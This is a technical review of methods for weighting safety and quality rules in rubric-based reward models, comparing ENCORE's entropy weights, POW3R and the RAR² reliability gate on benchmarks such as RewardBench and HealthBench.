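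The labels that define accuracy have problems too. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that reward models can reach only about 60 to 70% accuracy on older preference data such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, because the annotators disagreed with each other. According to the LessWrong post *do reward models encode what their labels claim*, HH-RLHF also mixes two kinds of label: in one part annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other the less harmful one. A rule against discrimination, for example, is little use for predicting which of two cake recipes is more helpful. A safety rule's accuracy on the full dataset therefore depends partly on how well it predicts helpfulness.

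Li and colleagues also give a theorem, which covers the extreme case of a rule that can't tell better responses from worse ones.

### Results on RewardBench

The team tested the reward model on the safety part of RewardBench, which has 740 pairs of responses in five subsets. The better response is a refusal in four subsets. In the fifth, XSTest Should Respond, the user asks a harmless question that contains an alarming word, and the better response answers it.

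The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly, with the number of pairs in brackets. The overall score counts every pair equally.

| Reward model | DoNotAnswer (136) | Refusals Dangerous (100) | Refusals Offensive (100) | XSTest Should Refuse (154) | XSTest Should Respond (250) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, ENCORE weights | 91.9 | 98.0 | 100 | 98.1 | 72.4 | 88.5 |
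| Ten heads, gating network | 77.2 | 97.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4 | 98.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten heads, random weights | 81.6 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| One rule picked at random | 66.4 | 90.6 | 99.3 | 98.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Single Bradley–Terry head, Skywork start | 80.8 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Single Bradley–Terry head, default start | 84.5 | 92.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 13.6 | 66.6 |

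ENCORE gets 22 more pairs right than equal weights, a gain of 3 percentage points, with 17 of them in DoNotAnswer and five in XSTest Should Respond. The two models tie in each of the other three subsets, where both already get almost every pair right. Compared with the gating network, ENCORE gets 20 more pairs right in DoNotAnswer and one more in Refusals Dangerous, but three fewer in XSTest Should Respond. A developer worried mainly about refusals of harmless requests would therefore have a slight reason to prefer the gating network.

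The refusal is the correct choice in 490 of the benchmark's 740 pairs, so a reward model that always preferred it would score 66.2, almost the same as the single head with the default start. That single head gets only 14% of the harmless questions right. A stronger preference for refusals isn't the best explanation for ENCORE's lead over equal weights, because ENCORE also does slightly better on the harmless questions.

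The gap of 22 pairs is probably not just luck, so another 740 questions of the same kind would likely give a similar result. The gap would be significant under a standard test unless the two models disagreed on more than about 120 pairs, and two models with the same heads and fairly similar weights should disagree on fewer.

It is less clear that using entropy caused the improvement. The random weights are a poor comparison because the team drew them uniformly from all possible sets of weights, which usually produces lopsided sets. With ten rules, the largest random weight averages 29%, more than any rule could get under ENCORE if the judge used eleven scores. ENCORE might beat random weights partly because its weights are closer to equal. That can't explain why it also beat equal weights, but many other small adjustments to equal weights might have worked as well.

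The ENCORE paper averages three sets of random weights. A stronger test would be to shuffle ENCORE's ten weights among the rules a few thousand times and count how often a shuffled set scores 88.5 or more. This would take little compute because the heads already exist. If shuffled sets almost never scored that high, it would be much better evidence that low-entropy rules deserve the extra weight.

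### Using only five rules

Li and colleagues also tried averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy, which might suit a developer who can't score all ten. This scored 87.3, compared with 84.3 for five rules picked at random. Using all ten with ENCORE weights still did better, but only by nine pairs.

The lead over five random rules is also 22 pairs, but here 17 of them are in XSTest Should Respond and only four are in DoNotAnswer. So low-entropy rules seem to help in both tests, but with different kinds of question.

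The five randomly chosen rules also scored 87.5% on DoNotAnswer, against 79.4% for all ten with equal weights. Dropping half of the rules without looking at their entropy therefore gained 11 pairs in the subset that accounts for most of ENCORE's lead. Some of the ten rules evidently lower the score there, so a method can gain a lot by happening to reduce their weight. Testing all 252 possible sets of five rules would have shown how unusual the low-entropy set is.

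### A second starting model

The main results use a model initialized from the weights of Skywork-Reward, a public reward model. The team repeated the test with FsfairX, another public reward model, built on Llama 3 8B. The FsfairX results contain an error. ENCORE's five subset scores are identical to those from the five-rule test, which started from Skywork-Reward, but the overall score is different. The version published in 2026 prints the same scores.

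The table compares each overall score in the paper with the score that follows from its own subset figures.

| Reward model | Overall score in the paper | Overall score recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, ENCORE weights | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| Ten heads, random weights | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Single Bradley–Terry head, FsfairX start | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| One rule picked at random | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 77.7 | 76.8 |
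| Single Bradley–Terry head, default start | 72.4 | 72.4 |

Two different models are very unlikely to match on all five subsets, so someone probably copied the wrong row, and 83.1 may well be the true score. ENCORE comes first either way, but it leads random weights by either 2.5 points or almost 7. Readers can't tell from the paper which subsets the lead comes from. The equal-weights row has a smaller mismatch, possibly because 76.7 was mistyped.

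Equal weights also do surprisingly badly with this starting model. They lose to random weights and even to a single rule picked at random, though they beat both in the main test. They get only 42% of the harmless questions right, down from 70% in the main test. A large lead over equal weights is therefore less impressive here. The team did not report results for a gating network in this test.

### The starting models scored higher

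The starting model affects the score much more than the weighting of the heads does. For the single-head models, starting from Skywork's parameters raises the score from 66.6 to 82.7, a gain of 119 pairs, 116 of them on harmless questions. The gain is consistent with Skywork's training data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes data that includes refusals as the better response to harmful requests and helpful answers as the better response to harmless ones. RewardBench's safety section tests these same preferences.

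The original Skywork model scores 90.6 on this section according to its own paper, higher than ENCORE's 88.5. The ENCORE paper doesn't mention this. The same is true of FsfairX, for which Lambert and colleagues report 87.8, compared with 83.1 for the ENCORE model built on it (or 87.3, if the subset scores are the correct ones).

The description of the single-head models suggests that the team trained them further on HH-PKU. If so, the extra training lowered Skywork's score by about eight points, and ENCORE's ten heads recovered most of the loss. Alternatively, the two papers may have used different benchmark setups. Either way, a developer who already had Skywork and only wanted a high safety score on RewardBench had no reason to use ENCORE. ENCORE does give a developer ten separate scores to inspect and reweight, which Skywork's single head doesn't offer.

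ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 heads and a gating network, also scores higher, with 92.2. ENCORE beat a gating network that uses the same idea on ENCORE's ten heads, but that isn't the same as beating ArmoRM. However, ArmoRM learned from far more data, and the ENCORE experiment compares weighting methods more cleanly than a comparison of finished models would. Li and colleagues say their main aim was to compare entropy weights with simple alternatives.

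The tests also compared ENCORE with six general-purpose language models that judged the responses directly. ENCORE used a much smaller model and beat both Claude 3.5, which scored 81.6, and GPT-4o, which scored 80.8. The lead is uncertain, though, because *Skywork-Reward* lists the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 88.1, almost level with ENCORE. The two GPT-4o scores may differ because of the version or the prompt. Four of the six judges were far better than ENCORE on harmless questions. GPT-4o got 95.6% of them right and Llama 3.1 70B got 94.0%, against ENCORE's 72.4%. All six had their lowest scores on DoNotAnswer, where GPT-4o got 39.0%.

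### No policy was trained

In all of these tests, a reward model chooses between two finished responses. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the combined reward, so their results don't show whether ENCORE's weights produce a safer chatbot than equal weights, or one that refuses fewer requests it should answer. The ranking test also doesn't measure how much higher one response scores than the other, which affects how strongly training pushes the policy.

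Testing ENCORE on a harder benchmark would have helped a little. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average than on the original RewardBench. Its scores also correlate strongly with how well the reward models work in later use. The ENCORE paper cites this benchmark but gives no results on it.

*RAR^2*, the later method that switches off rules with unstable judgments, included the missing experiment, comparing policies with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters trained with and without the switch. But it measured reliability by repeating judgments and doesn't cite ENCORE, so its results don't test entropy weights.

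## Does low rating entropy mean that a rule is reliable?

ENCORE gives more weight to rules whose scores bunch together, and in its tests those rules picked the preferred response more often. But scores may bunch together because the judge applies the rule cleanly, because hardly any response breaks it, or because the judge gives everything the same score. The theorem Li and colleagues use to support their method doesn't distinguish between these cases.

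### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about a developer who learns the weights from preference pairs instead of calculating them from entropy. In pair i, let d_ki be the margin under rule k, meaning the score of the correct response minus the score of the incorrect one. The combined margin is G_i = Σ_k w_k d_ki, and the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs is

L = Σ_i ln(1 + exp(−G_i)).

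Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For rule k, the slope is

∂L/∂w_k = −Σ_i σ(−G_i) d_ki

where σ(−G_i) is the probability that the current weights give to the wrong response. Training therefore raises a rule's weight if the rule tends to favour the correct response, especially in pairs that the model still gets wrong. The argument then runs as follows:

1. All the weights start at zero, so σ(−G_i) is 1/2 for every pair. With N pairs, the slope is −N/2 times the rule's average margin.
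2. A high-entropy rule has nearly uniform scores, so it resembles random guessing and its average margin is zero.
3. The slope is then close to zero, and the weight stays where it started.
4. As other weights grow, σ(−G_i) starts to vary between pairs. The slope stays near zero as long as the rule's margins are uncorrelated with it.

The calculus is correct, but the argument also assumes that uniform scores resemble random guessing, which is not true in general. Suppose a yes/no rule gives 1 to the correct response in every pair and 0 to the other. Half of all responses get each score, so the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for a rule with two scores. Yet the average margin is 1, the largest possible, and training raises this rule's weight as fast as it can raise the weight of any rule.

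A finer rating scale doesn't help. Suppose a judge scores a third of the pairs 0.2 against 0, a third 0.6 against 0.4, and a third 1 against 0.8, always giving the correct response the higher score. The rule is never wrong, but the entropy is again at its maximum because all six scores appear equally often. Swapping the two scores in every pair would reverse the margins and make the rule wrong every time, but it wouldn't change the entropy, which depends only on how often each score appears.

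The theorem avoids this problem by defining a "maximally entropic" rule as one that "does not rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones", which is a definition of an uninformative rule. So the theorem shows that uninformative rules get little weight, which is unsurprising, but it doesn't show that high-entropy rules are uninformative.

A rule that is uninformative on its own can still be useful if it corrects a bias in another rule. Suppose the helpfulness score is too high for long answers, while better and worse answers have the same average length. A verbosity score then has an average margin of zero. But the model makes most of its mistakes when the worse answer is longer, so the verbosity margins are correlated with σ(−G_i), and training gives verbosity a negative weight. NVIDIA's search also gave verbosity a negative weight, but ENCORE's formula can't produce one.

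The version of the paper published in 2026 adds a remark that extends the theorem beyond the extreme case. Li and colleagues argue that if a rule's ratings are very noisy, its average margin will be small and training will raise its weight less. They conclude that entropy is a "smooth proxy for informativeness". This claim is more reasonable than the theorem's, but it holds only if noisy rules have higher entropy than informative ones, which depends on the rules.

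### Entropy is an upper limit on information

A standard identity from information theory splits a rule's entropy into two parts:

H(S) = I(S;Z) + H(S|Z)

Here S is the score and Z is the correct label, such as whether the response breaks the rule. I(S;Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the label from the score and is zero if the two are unrelated. H(S|Z) is the entropy that remains in the score among responses with the same correct label. Much of that remaining entropy may be noise, but some may reflect real differences in severity if the judge scores on a scale.

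ENCORE penalises the sum of the two parts, so it treats a highly informative rule the same as a rule that is all noise if their entropy is equal. Because H(S|Z) can't be negative, a rule can't carry more information than its entropy, and a rule with zero entropy carries none.

The table shows four yes/no rules and the weight each would get if ENCORE combined them at its default temperature. Entropy and information are in nats, the units used with natural logarithms.

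| Rule | Entropy | Information | Remainder | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all responses break it, and the judge is always right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 21% |
| The judge tosses a coin | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 21% |
| One response in a hundred breaks it, and the judge is always right | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 29% |
| The judge always gives the same score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The most informative rule gets the same weight as the coin toss, and the rule that carries no information at all gets the most.

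A rule against giving instructions for making nerve gas and a rule against opening with the word "Sure" would get the same weight if responses broke them equally rarely. A developer might be happy with that weight for the nerve gas rule, which should count heavily on the few occasions when it matters, but the other rule would count just as heavily. The weight also depends on the dataset. If the developer adds prompts designed to provoke violations, and a fifth of responses now break the nerve gas rule, its entropy rises to 0.50. Its weight relative to the constant rule falls by about 20%, although the judge is still always right and the rule is just as important.

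The same examples show when entropy does reflect noise. Suppose the judge starts to mislabel 5% of responses at random. For the rule that one response in a hundred breaks, entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.22 while information falls by more than half, so ENCORE correctly lowers the weight. But ENCORE doesn't lower the weight of the rule that half of all responses break, because its entropy stays at 0.69 even though information falls from 0.69 to 0.49. Entropy is a reasonable proxy for noise among rules that are broken rarely and at about the same rate, but I don't expect a typical list of safety rules to meet that condition.

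### Rules that never vary

Li and colleagues associate low entropy with "confident and consistent ratings". A judge that always gives the same score on a rule is perfectly consistent, so how should that rule be weighted?

Constant rules are a fairly weak objection to ENCORE. A constant rule, like the toxicity rule in the measles example, can't change which response wins. It also doesn't change the relative weights of the other rules, because the ratio of any two weights depends only on those two rules' entropies. It only shrinks the margins between responses in the combined reward. The ten rules that Li and colleagues tested almost certainly didn't include a constant one, since a rule with zero entropy and no ability to pick winners would have spoiled the correlation they found.

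A nearly constant rule is more dangerous. Suppose the judge rates 99% of responses 1 and the other 1%, chosen at random, 0. The entropy is 0.056, so the rule gets as much weight as the nerve gas rule did at first, but its effect on the ranking is random.

Other methods also discard constant rules. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules*, Li and colleagues pick the five rules with the largest score gaps between two responses, explaining that a rule can't separate two responses that both satisfy it perfectly. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing rubrics automatically, recommends leaving out criteria that any existing model would pass and criteria that a simple judge can't grade reliably. It therefore treats discrimination and accuracy as separate requirements.

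*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives more weight to rules that spread responses out. For each rule, a judge compares every pair among eight responses to the same prompt, counting a tie as half a win. A rule's weight rises with the standard deviation of the responses' rescaled win rates and falls if another rule ranks the responses the same way. A rule gets zero weight if all eight responses tie on it. The method then mixes these weights with preset importance weights.

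Shen and colleagues also tried an entropy weighting. Like ENCORE, it penalises high entropy, but it has the opposite effect on a constant rule, which scores every response the same. ENCORE favours such a rule because its ratings have the lowest possible entropy. Shen and colleagues measure how evenly wins are spread over the responses, so a constant rule has maximum entropy, and their method also explicitly sets its weight to zero. A developer who reads only that a method "penalises entropy" can't tell whether it favours or penalises a constant rule.

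Shen and colleagues trained policies with each set of weights. The average score on four benchmarks was 63.0 with the standard deviation method, 61.5 with their entropy weights, and 60.2 with the importance weights alone. The same judge model provided the training rewards and graded the benchmarks, so gaps this small may partly reflect that model's biases. The experiment also did not directly test ENCORE's version of entropy.

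Benchmark results don't show which principle is right. ENCORE's five low-entropy rules beat five random ones, but so did the five rules with the largest gaps. A reward model trained on labels from the largest-gap rules scored 95.1 on RewardBench's safety section, compared with 93.3 for five random rules and 93.9 for all 100. The two principles can also favor the same rule. If nearly all responses respect privacy but one of the two measles answers names Sam, the privacy rule has low entropy over the dataset and a large gap on that pair. Li and colleagues suggest that future work combine the methods by adding an entropy penalty to the formula that selects rules by their gaps.

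### How ties affect accuracy

Rules with low entropy produce many ties, so the correlation between entropy and accuracy depends on how ties are counted. The ENCORE preprint counts a rule as correct only when the preferred response scores strictly higher, so a tie is a mistake. A rule that gives every response the same score therefore has an accuracy of 0%, but it would have 50% if ties counted as half right, as in *MatrixReward*.

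Counting ties as mistakes tends to make low-entropy rules look less accurate. If the two responses in a pair were scored independently, they would tie with a probability of at least exp(−H), so accuracy could not exceed 1 − exp(−H). That limit is 5% for an entropy of 0.056, 55% for 0.8 and 86% for 2.0. Real pairs answer the same prompt, which probably makes ties more common. Li and colleagues nevertheless found a strong correlation between low entropy and high accuracy. If they followed their printed definition, which counts ties as mistakes, this result favours ENCORE.

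If the code counted ties as correct, a constant rule would score 100%, and the negative correlation could be largely an artefact. There is no sign that this happened, and someone could check fairly quickly because Li and colleagues released their code and data.

### Why might the correlation hold anyway?

Li and colleagues suggest that high-entropy rules behave like random guessing. This is plausible for a vague rule, because a judge may scatter its scores when the rule's requirements are unclear. They also suggest that human annotators are low-entropy raters, more decisive than the judge. The data can't show this, because the annotators never rated responses under the ten rules.

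Another possibility is that some rules often don't apply. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested on ENCORE's data. Li and colleagues single out a rule that requires responses to condemn violence as having notably high entropy. If the user asks for a cake recipe, neither response will condemn violence, and the judge must decide whether silence deserves 0, 1 or something in between. A ban on toxic language is easier to apply, because a recipe without insults clearly complies. Such a ban will also matter in many more pairs in datasets full of hostile and dangerous prompts.

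The next table gives an invented example. When a rule is relevant, the response that people prefer always gets 1 and the other gets 0. When a prohibition is irrelevant, both responses get 1. When the duty to condemn violence is irrelevant, the judge picks one of five scores at random for each response.

| Rule | Entropy | Accuracy if ties are wrong | Accuracy if ties are half right | Accuracy without ties |
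|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, relevant to 60% of pairs | 0.61 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Prohibition, relevant to 10% of pairs | 0.20 | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| Duty, relevant to 10% of pairs | 1.60 | 46% | 55% | 56% |

The common prohibition has lower entropy and higher accuracy than the duty however ties are counted, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found. But the rare prohibition is less accurate than the duty if ties count as wrong, and no more accurate if they count as half right. So under the paper's definition of accuracy, random scores on irrelevant prompts aren't enough to explain the correlation. The low-entropy rules must also be relevant more often, or the judge's scores on irrelevant prompts must go against people's preferences. For example, the judge might reward an unprompted lecture about violence that annotators found annoying.

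*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support for the idea that duties are hard to judge. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five judge models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. Four of the five most disputed rules require the response to display something, such as to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" or "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It is hard to judge whether a response about spreadsheets, for example, does either. He and colleagues also point out that methods for training on a constitution don't explicitly check whether a rule applies.

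However, their results are also consistent with the rules being vague, since telling the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, usually reduced the disagreement. Their entropy also measures disagreement between judges, which ENCORE's does not, so a rule could have high entropy on only one of the two measures.

*C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and testing constitutions, compared principles with human choices in five preference datasets and found that positively framed principles matched those choices better than negatively framed ones. Positive wording therefore isn't a problem in itself, but wording is a poor guide to whether a rule is relevant. "Is polite" is positive and applies to almost any response, whereas "condemns violence" rarely applies.

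### How to separate the explanations

A fairly small experiment could help answer this question. Researchers could write each rule in two forms on the same topic, such as "condemns violence" and "does not endorse violence". The judge would first decide whether the rule applied to each prompt, then rate the same human-labelled pairs under both forms. Researchers would then recalculate entropy and accuracy using only the relevant pairs, and report accuracy under each way of counting ties.

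If vague rules cause the correlation, high-entropy rules should still be inaccurate on the pairs where they apply. If irrelevance causes it, their accuracy should rise sharply on those pairs, and the correlation should mostly disappear. Asking the judge to rate each response several times would also help. *RAR^2* uses repeated judgments to separate noise from stable differences between responses.

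The experiment should use more than ten rules. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules* provides a pool of 100, and a correlation of −0.84 across 100 rules would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.89 to −0.77, far narrower than the interval for ten. Llama3-70B has already rated responses under all 100 rules, but those responses have no human preference labels, so the judge would have to rate a labelled dataset such as HH-RLHF.

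If a rule is vague, the developer should rewrite it, and a lower weight is sensible until then. If a rule is accurate but seldom relevant, it should keep its weight, and the judge should be allowed to answer "not applicable". Lowering its weight in every conversation, as ENCORE does, would weaken it in the ones it was written for.

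## Can repeated or multiple judgments show which rules to trust?

Asking a judge to score the same response several times shows whether it would give the same score again, which rating entropy can't reveal. If a response passes the privacy rule on only three of five attempts, its score depends partly on chance. Passing all five would make the verdict reproducible, though not necessarily correct. *RAR²* uses repeated judgments like these in its gate, which switches off unreliable rules. Other methods use one judgment per rule or compare ratings from different judges.

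### Differences between responses and judge noise

Suppose the policy writes 16 replies to the measles prompt and a judge checks each one once for privacy. Eight pass and eight fail. The judge may have failed the eight replies that name Sam, or it may have decided at random. We can't tell which from one round, because both could produce the same count. Over five rounds, a consistent judge would pass each reply either five times or never, while a random one would pass most replies two or three times.

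*RAR²* expresses this as a split of the variance. Let q be the probability that the judge passes a particular response, and let v be a single verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then

Var(v) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term measures how much the pass probability differs between responses. The second measures noise, which is the variation between repeated verdicts on the same response. The first term is 0.25 and the second is 0 for the consistent judge, and these values are swapped for the random one. One round of verdicts can only be used to estimate the total, which is 0.25 for both judges, so it can't distinguish them.

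The first term's share of the total is called φ, and it equals the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. Averaging K verdicts leaves the first term alone and divides the second by K. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from differences between responses, is therefore

ρ_K = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ).

If φ is 0.3, ρ is 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68, when the judge gives five verdicts, and 0.81 when it gives ten. With one verdict, ρ equals φ, but the developer cannot estimate φ because the probability of the observed verdicts then depends only on the overall pass rate.

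Even strong judges often score the same response differently when they grade it again. *RAR²* had three recent models grade the same 100 responses to legal and financial questions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave 76% of the responses the same total score all four times, Claude Opus 5 did so for 62%, and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly split the variance in scores from two older and smaller judges, attributing 44.7% to noise and 55.3% to differences between questions. Training compares responses to the same question, which probably differ less in quality than responses to different questions, so noise could make up a larger share of the variance there.

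### Weighting rules by contrast alone

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) use only one verdict per rule and response. Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to rules that some of the policy's responses pass and others fail. Rules that every response passes or every response fails get less weight, since they can't affect training. They found that, before training, 17–26% of the rules had only passes among the sampled responses and another 20–33% had only failures.

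POW3R first calculates the standard deviation of each rule's verdicts, with a small constant added so that it never reaches zero:

g_k = √(p_k(1 − p_k) + 0.0001)

Here p_k is the share of responses that pass. The target for the rule's multiplier is

0.5 + 0.5 · g_k / (average g in the rule's category),

limited to between 0.67 and 1.5. After each pass through the training prompts, the multiplier moves a fifth of the way to its target. POW3R then multiplies the rule's human-assigned weight by it. Every category keeps the same share of the reward, so a safety category can't lose out to a style category.

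Suppose a category has two equally important rules. Half of the responses pass the first rule and all pass the second. The rules' targets are 1.48 and 0.67, so the first rule gets about 2.2 times the weight of the second.

Moving weight away from constant rules has less effect than it seems to. Tyagi and colleagues report that it widened the spread of rewards by 25–37%, but they train with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a wider spread alone makes no difference. POW3R changes the training signal only when it changes the relative weights of rules that do vary, including rules in different categories.

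The POW3R paper tested the method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rules written by doctors, and on its own dataset of questions about images. One policy with 4 billion parameters scored 29.6 on HealthBench with fixed weights, 30.5 when all categories had equal shares, and 32.7 with POW3R. For the other two policies on HealthBench, POW3R beat equal category shares by 0.8 and 1.0 points. Across both datasets and six outside benchmarks, POW3R came first in 24 of 30 comparisons.

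Random verdicts can have high contrast, so weighting rules by contrast can favor a rule that the judge applies at random. Suppose two of 16 responses break a privacy rule and the judge catches both, but it applies an equally important rule in the same category at random. The randomly applied rule gets about 23% more weight than the privacy rule. Tyagi and colleagues warn that any consistent bias in the judge's verdicts affects the weights, and this example shows that random errors do too.

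A developer with only one verdict per rule can also check each rule against the others. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat rules like exam questions. They estimate how hard each rule is to pass and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, then find the overall quality that best explains a response's passes and fails. With this estimate as the reward, one policy satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than with a fixed weighted sum, but two others showed almost no difference.

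The method assumes that all the rules measure one shared quality, which doesn't fit privacy and health advice well. Answer A in the measles example gives excellent advice but names Sam. If many responses were like it, the model could treat the privacy rule as uninformative even if every privacy judgment were correct.

### The reliability gate

*RAR²* samples 16 responses to each prompt and has the judge check every rule five times, which gives 80 verdicts per rule. It aims to keep a rule if at least half of the variance in the average verdicts comes from differences between responses. This condition, ρ ≥ 1/2, means that 2Kφ ≥ 1 + (K − 1)φ, which simplifies to

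φ ≥ 1 / (K + 1).

With five verdicts, the cut-off is φ = 1/6. A fairly noisy rule can pass if the responses differ enough on it, and a rule on which they differ little can pass if the judge is consistent.

Eighty verdicts give only a rough estimate of φ, so the method calculates the probability that φ is above the cut-off. This probability starts at 0.48, under a prior that favours low values, and the method then updates it with the verdicts. The gate keeps the rule if the updated probability is at least 0.55. If no rule qualifies, the method keeps them all. The method applies the gate separately to each prompt and only during training, and the final tests use every rule.

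The three methods treat the same kinds of rule very differently:

| Rule | ENCORE | POW3R | *RAR²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the responses break it, and the judge is always right | Low weight | Raised weight | Kept |
| The judge tosses a coin | Low weight | Raised weight | Usually dropped |
| The judge always gives the same verdict | Highest weight | Lowered weight | Kept, but can't affect training |

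Safety rules that responses rarely break are a harder case. The condition on φ doesn't include the pass rate, so the gate doesn't penalise a rule just because violations are rare. But when nearly everything passes, a single verdict can decide the outcome. The probabilities below follow from the paper's priors:

| Verdicts on 16 responses, five each | Probability that φ ≥ 1/6 | Gate, without exemptions |
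|---|---|---|
| All 80 are passes | just under 0.6 | Keeps the rule |
| One response fails all five times | over 0.99 | Keeps the rule |
| One response fails once | about 0.47 | Drops the rule |

Dropping the rule in the last row often does no harm, because the single failure is probably a mistake. But the failure may instead reflect a subtle violation that the judge detects only one time in five. In that case, dropping the rule removes the only penalty for that violation.

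*RAR²* therefore exempts rules that have too little evidence or that the developer protects for normative reasons. In the experiments, rules were protected if they had an importance weight of at least 8, positive or negative. A safety rule with a weight of 5 would not have been protected, so a developer who cares about rare violations should choose the protected rules by name. Protection also leaves the judge's errors in the reward, so protected rules need a better judge or clearer wording.

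Other methods are less careful with rare violations. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, drops rules that nearly every group of responses passes. The untrained model broke its "Uses allowed tools only" rule least often, in 2.8% of responses. If violations were independent, about one in five groups of eight responses would contain at least one.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) ignores a rule unless its reliability, measured in advance, is at least 0.8 and its scores vary enough within the group. Unlike *RAR²*, it doesn't redistribute the ignored rule's weight to the other rules.

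### Policies trained with the gate

*RAR²* trained two policies on medical, legal, financial and other professional questions. The baseline averages five verdicts for each rule and then applies the weighted sum from *Rubrics as Rewards*, so *RAR²*'s gain over it can't come from averaging alone. Each score is the average over five test sets and three training runs.

| Training reward | 4B policy | 30B policy |
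|---|---|---|
| All rules, no gate | 30.6 | 43.9 |
| POW3R | 32.1 | 45.6 |
| *RAR²* | 33.7 | 47.5 |

The gate scored highest on all five test sets for both policies, and scores usually varied by less than a point between runs. The gate helped most when the judge did little reasoning before each verdict, so developers with a weak judge have the most to gain. In that setting, the small policy scored 6.7% higher with the gate than with POW3R on HealthBench and 12.2% higher on PRBench, the legal and financial test.

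Over 40% of the rules on HealthBench counted as unstable during training. A rule was unstable if its five verdicts split four to one on more than about a quarter of the responses. The gate drops far fewer rules, because many unstable rules also show large differences between responses.

The appendix tests other ways to choose which rules to drop. These are the small policy's scores on HealthBench:

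| Gate | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| Drops the same share of rules at random | 43.1 |
| Estimates ρ directly and drops rules below 1/2 | 48.7 |
| Requires a probability of 0.40 | 46.7 |
| Requires a probability of 0.55 (the default) | 49.7 |
| Requires a probability of 0.70 | 44.6 |

Removing rules at random did worse than using no gate on all five test sets, so having fewer rules doesn't explain the gain. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the random version chose which rules to drop once for each prompt and left them out for all of training. *RAR²* chooses again each time, so a dropped rule can come back. A new random choice each time would have been a better control.

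The direct estimate achieves about 70% of the gain on HealthBench and needs only a few lines of arithmetic, so a developer could reasonably start with it.

The main practical worry is choosing the threshold. On HealthBench, a threshold of 0.40 removed 1.6% of the rules and hardly helped, while 0.70 removed 25.8% and did harm. Rules with a single failure score about 0.47, which is between 0.40 and the default, so dropping them may account for some of the default's benefit. The best threshold could easily differ for another judge or set of rules, so a developer should tune it on separate validation prompts.

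Collecting more verdicts per rule soon stops helping. Going from five to seven required 40% more judge calls, changed the scores by at most 0.54%, and lowered them in three of four tests. The judge calls can run in parallel, so training with the gate took less than 3% longer than without it, but five verdicts still use about five times as much compute as one.

### Stable judgments can be wrong

A developer can easily make a judge stable by using greedy decoding, where the language model always outputs the most probable next word instead of picking it partly at random, as it normally does. Repeated verdicts are then identical, so the noise term is zero and ρ is 1 for every rule that separates the responses at all. The gate would keep all of these rules.

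Greedy decoding also made the judge less accurate. On both HealthBench and PRBench, its agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than with long reasoning and some randomness in sampling. Choosing the judge with the most consistent verdicts would therefore have led to the less accurate one.

Averaging can reduce noise but can't correct a consistent mistake. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors on repeated attempts are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. But a judge that uses greedy decoding gives the same verdict on every attempt, so if it is right 65% of the time, repetition leaves it at 65%. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore tests consistency first, then compares the judge with humans in a separate step.

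*RAR²* acknowledges that its formula measures "reproducibility rather than correctness", and offers a comparison with experts as evidence that the remaining verdicts are accurate. On PRBench, where an item is one rule applied to one response, the training judge agreed with the experts on 72.2% of items without the gate and 95.9% with it. The second figure counts items that both the gated version and the experts dropped as agreements.

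The gate can't explain an improvement that large. It never changes a pass to a fail, and it dropped only 15.1% of the items. The judge had contradicted the experts on 27.8%, so at least 12.7% should still have had the wrong verdict, but the paper reports 1.8%. All four judges in the comparison also rated the same items, yet experts marked 14.6% of them for dropping with one judge and 12.6% with another. Whether a rule applies to a response shouldn't depend on which model is judging it, so the experts may have seen the judges' decisions.

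In a more convincing blind test, experts compared answers from two versions of the small policy, one trained with the gate and one without. They preferred the gated policy's answer for 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the other policy's for nine. On PRBench the count was 79 to 18. Filtering out unstable verdicts evidently improved the policy, even if the 95.9% figure is unreliable.

### Using more than one judge

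Repeating a judgment can't expose a mistake that the judge makes every time, but asking a different judge might. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with the same rules under five different judges. The policy's HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model.

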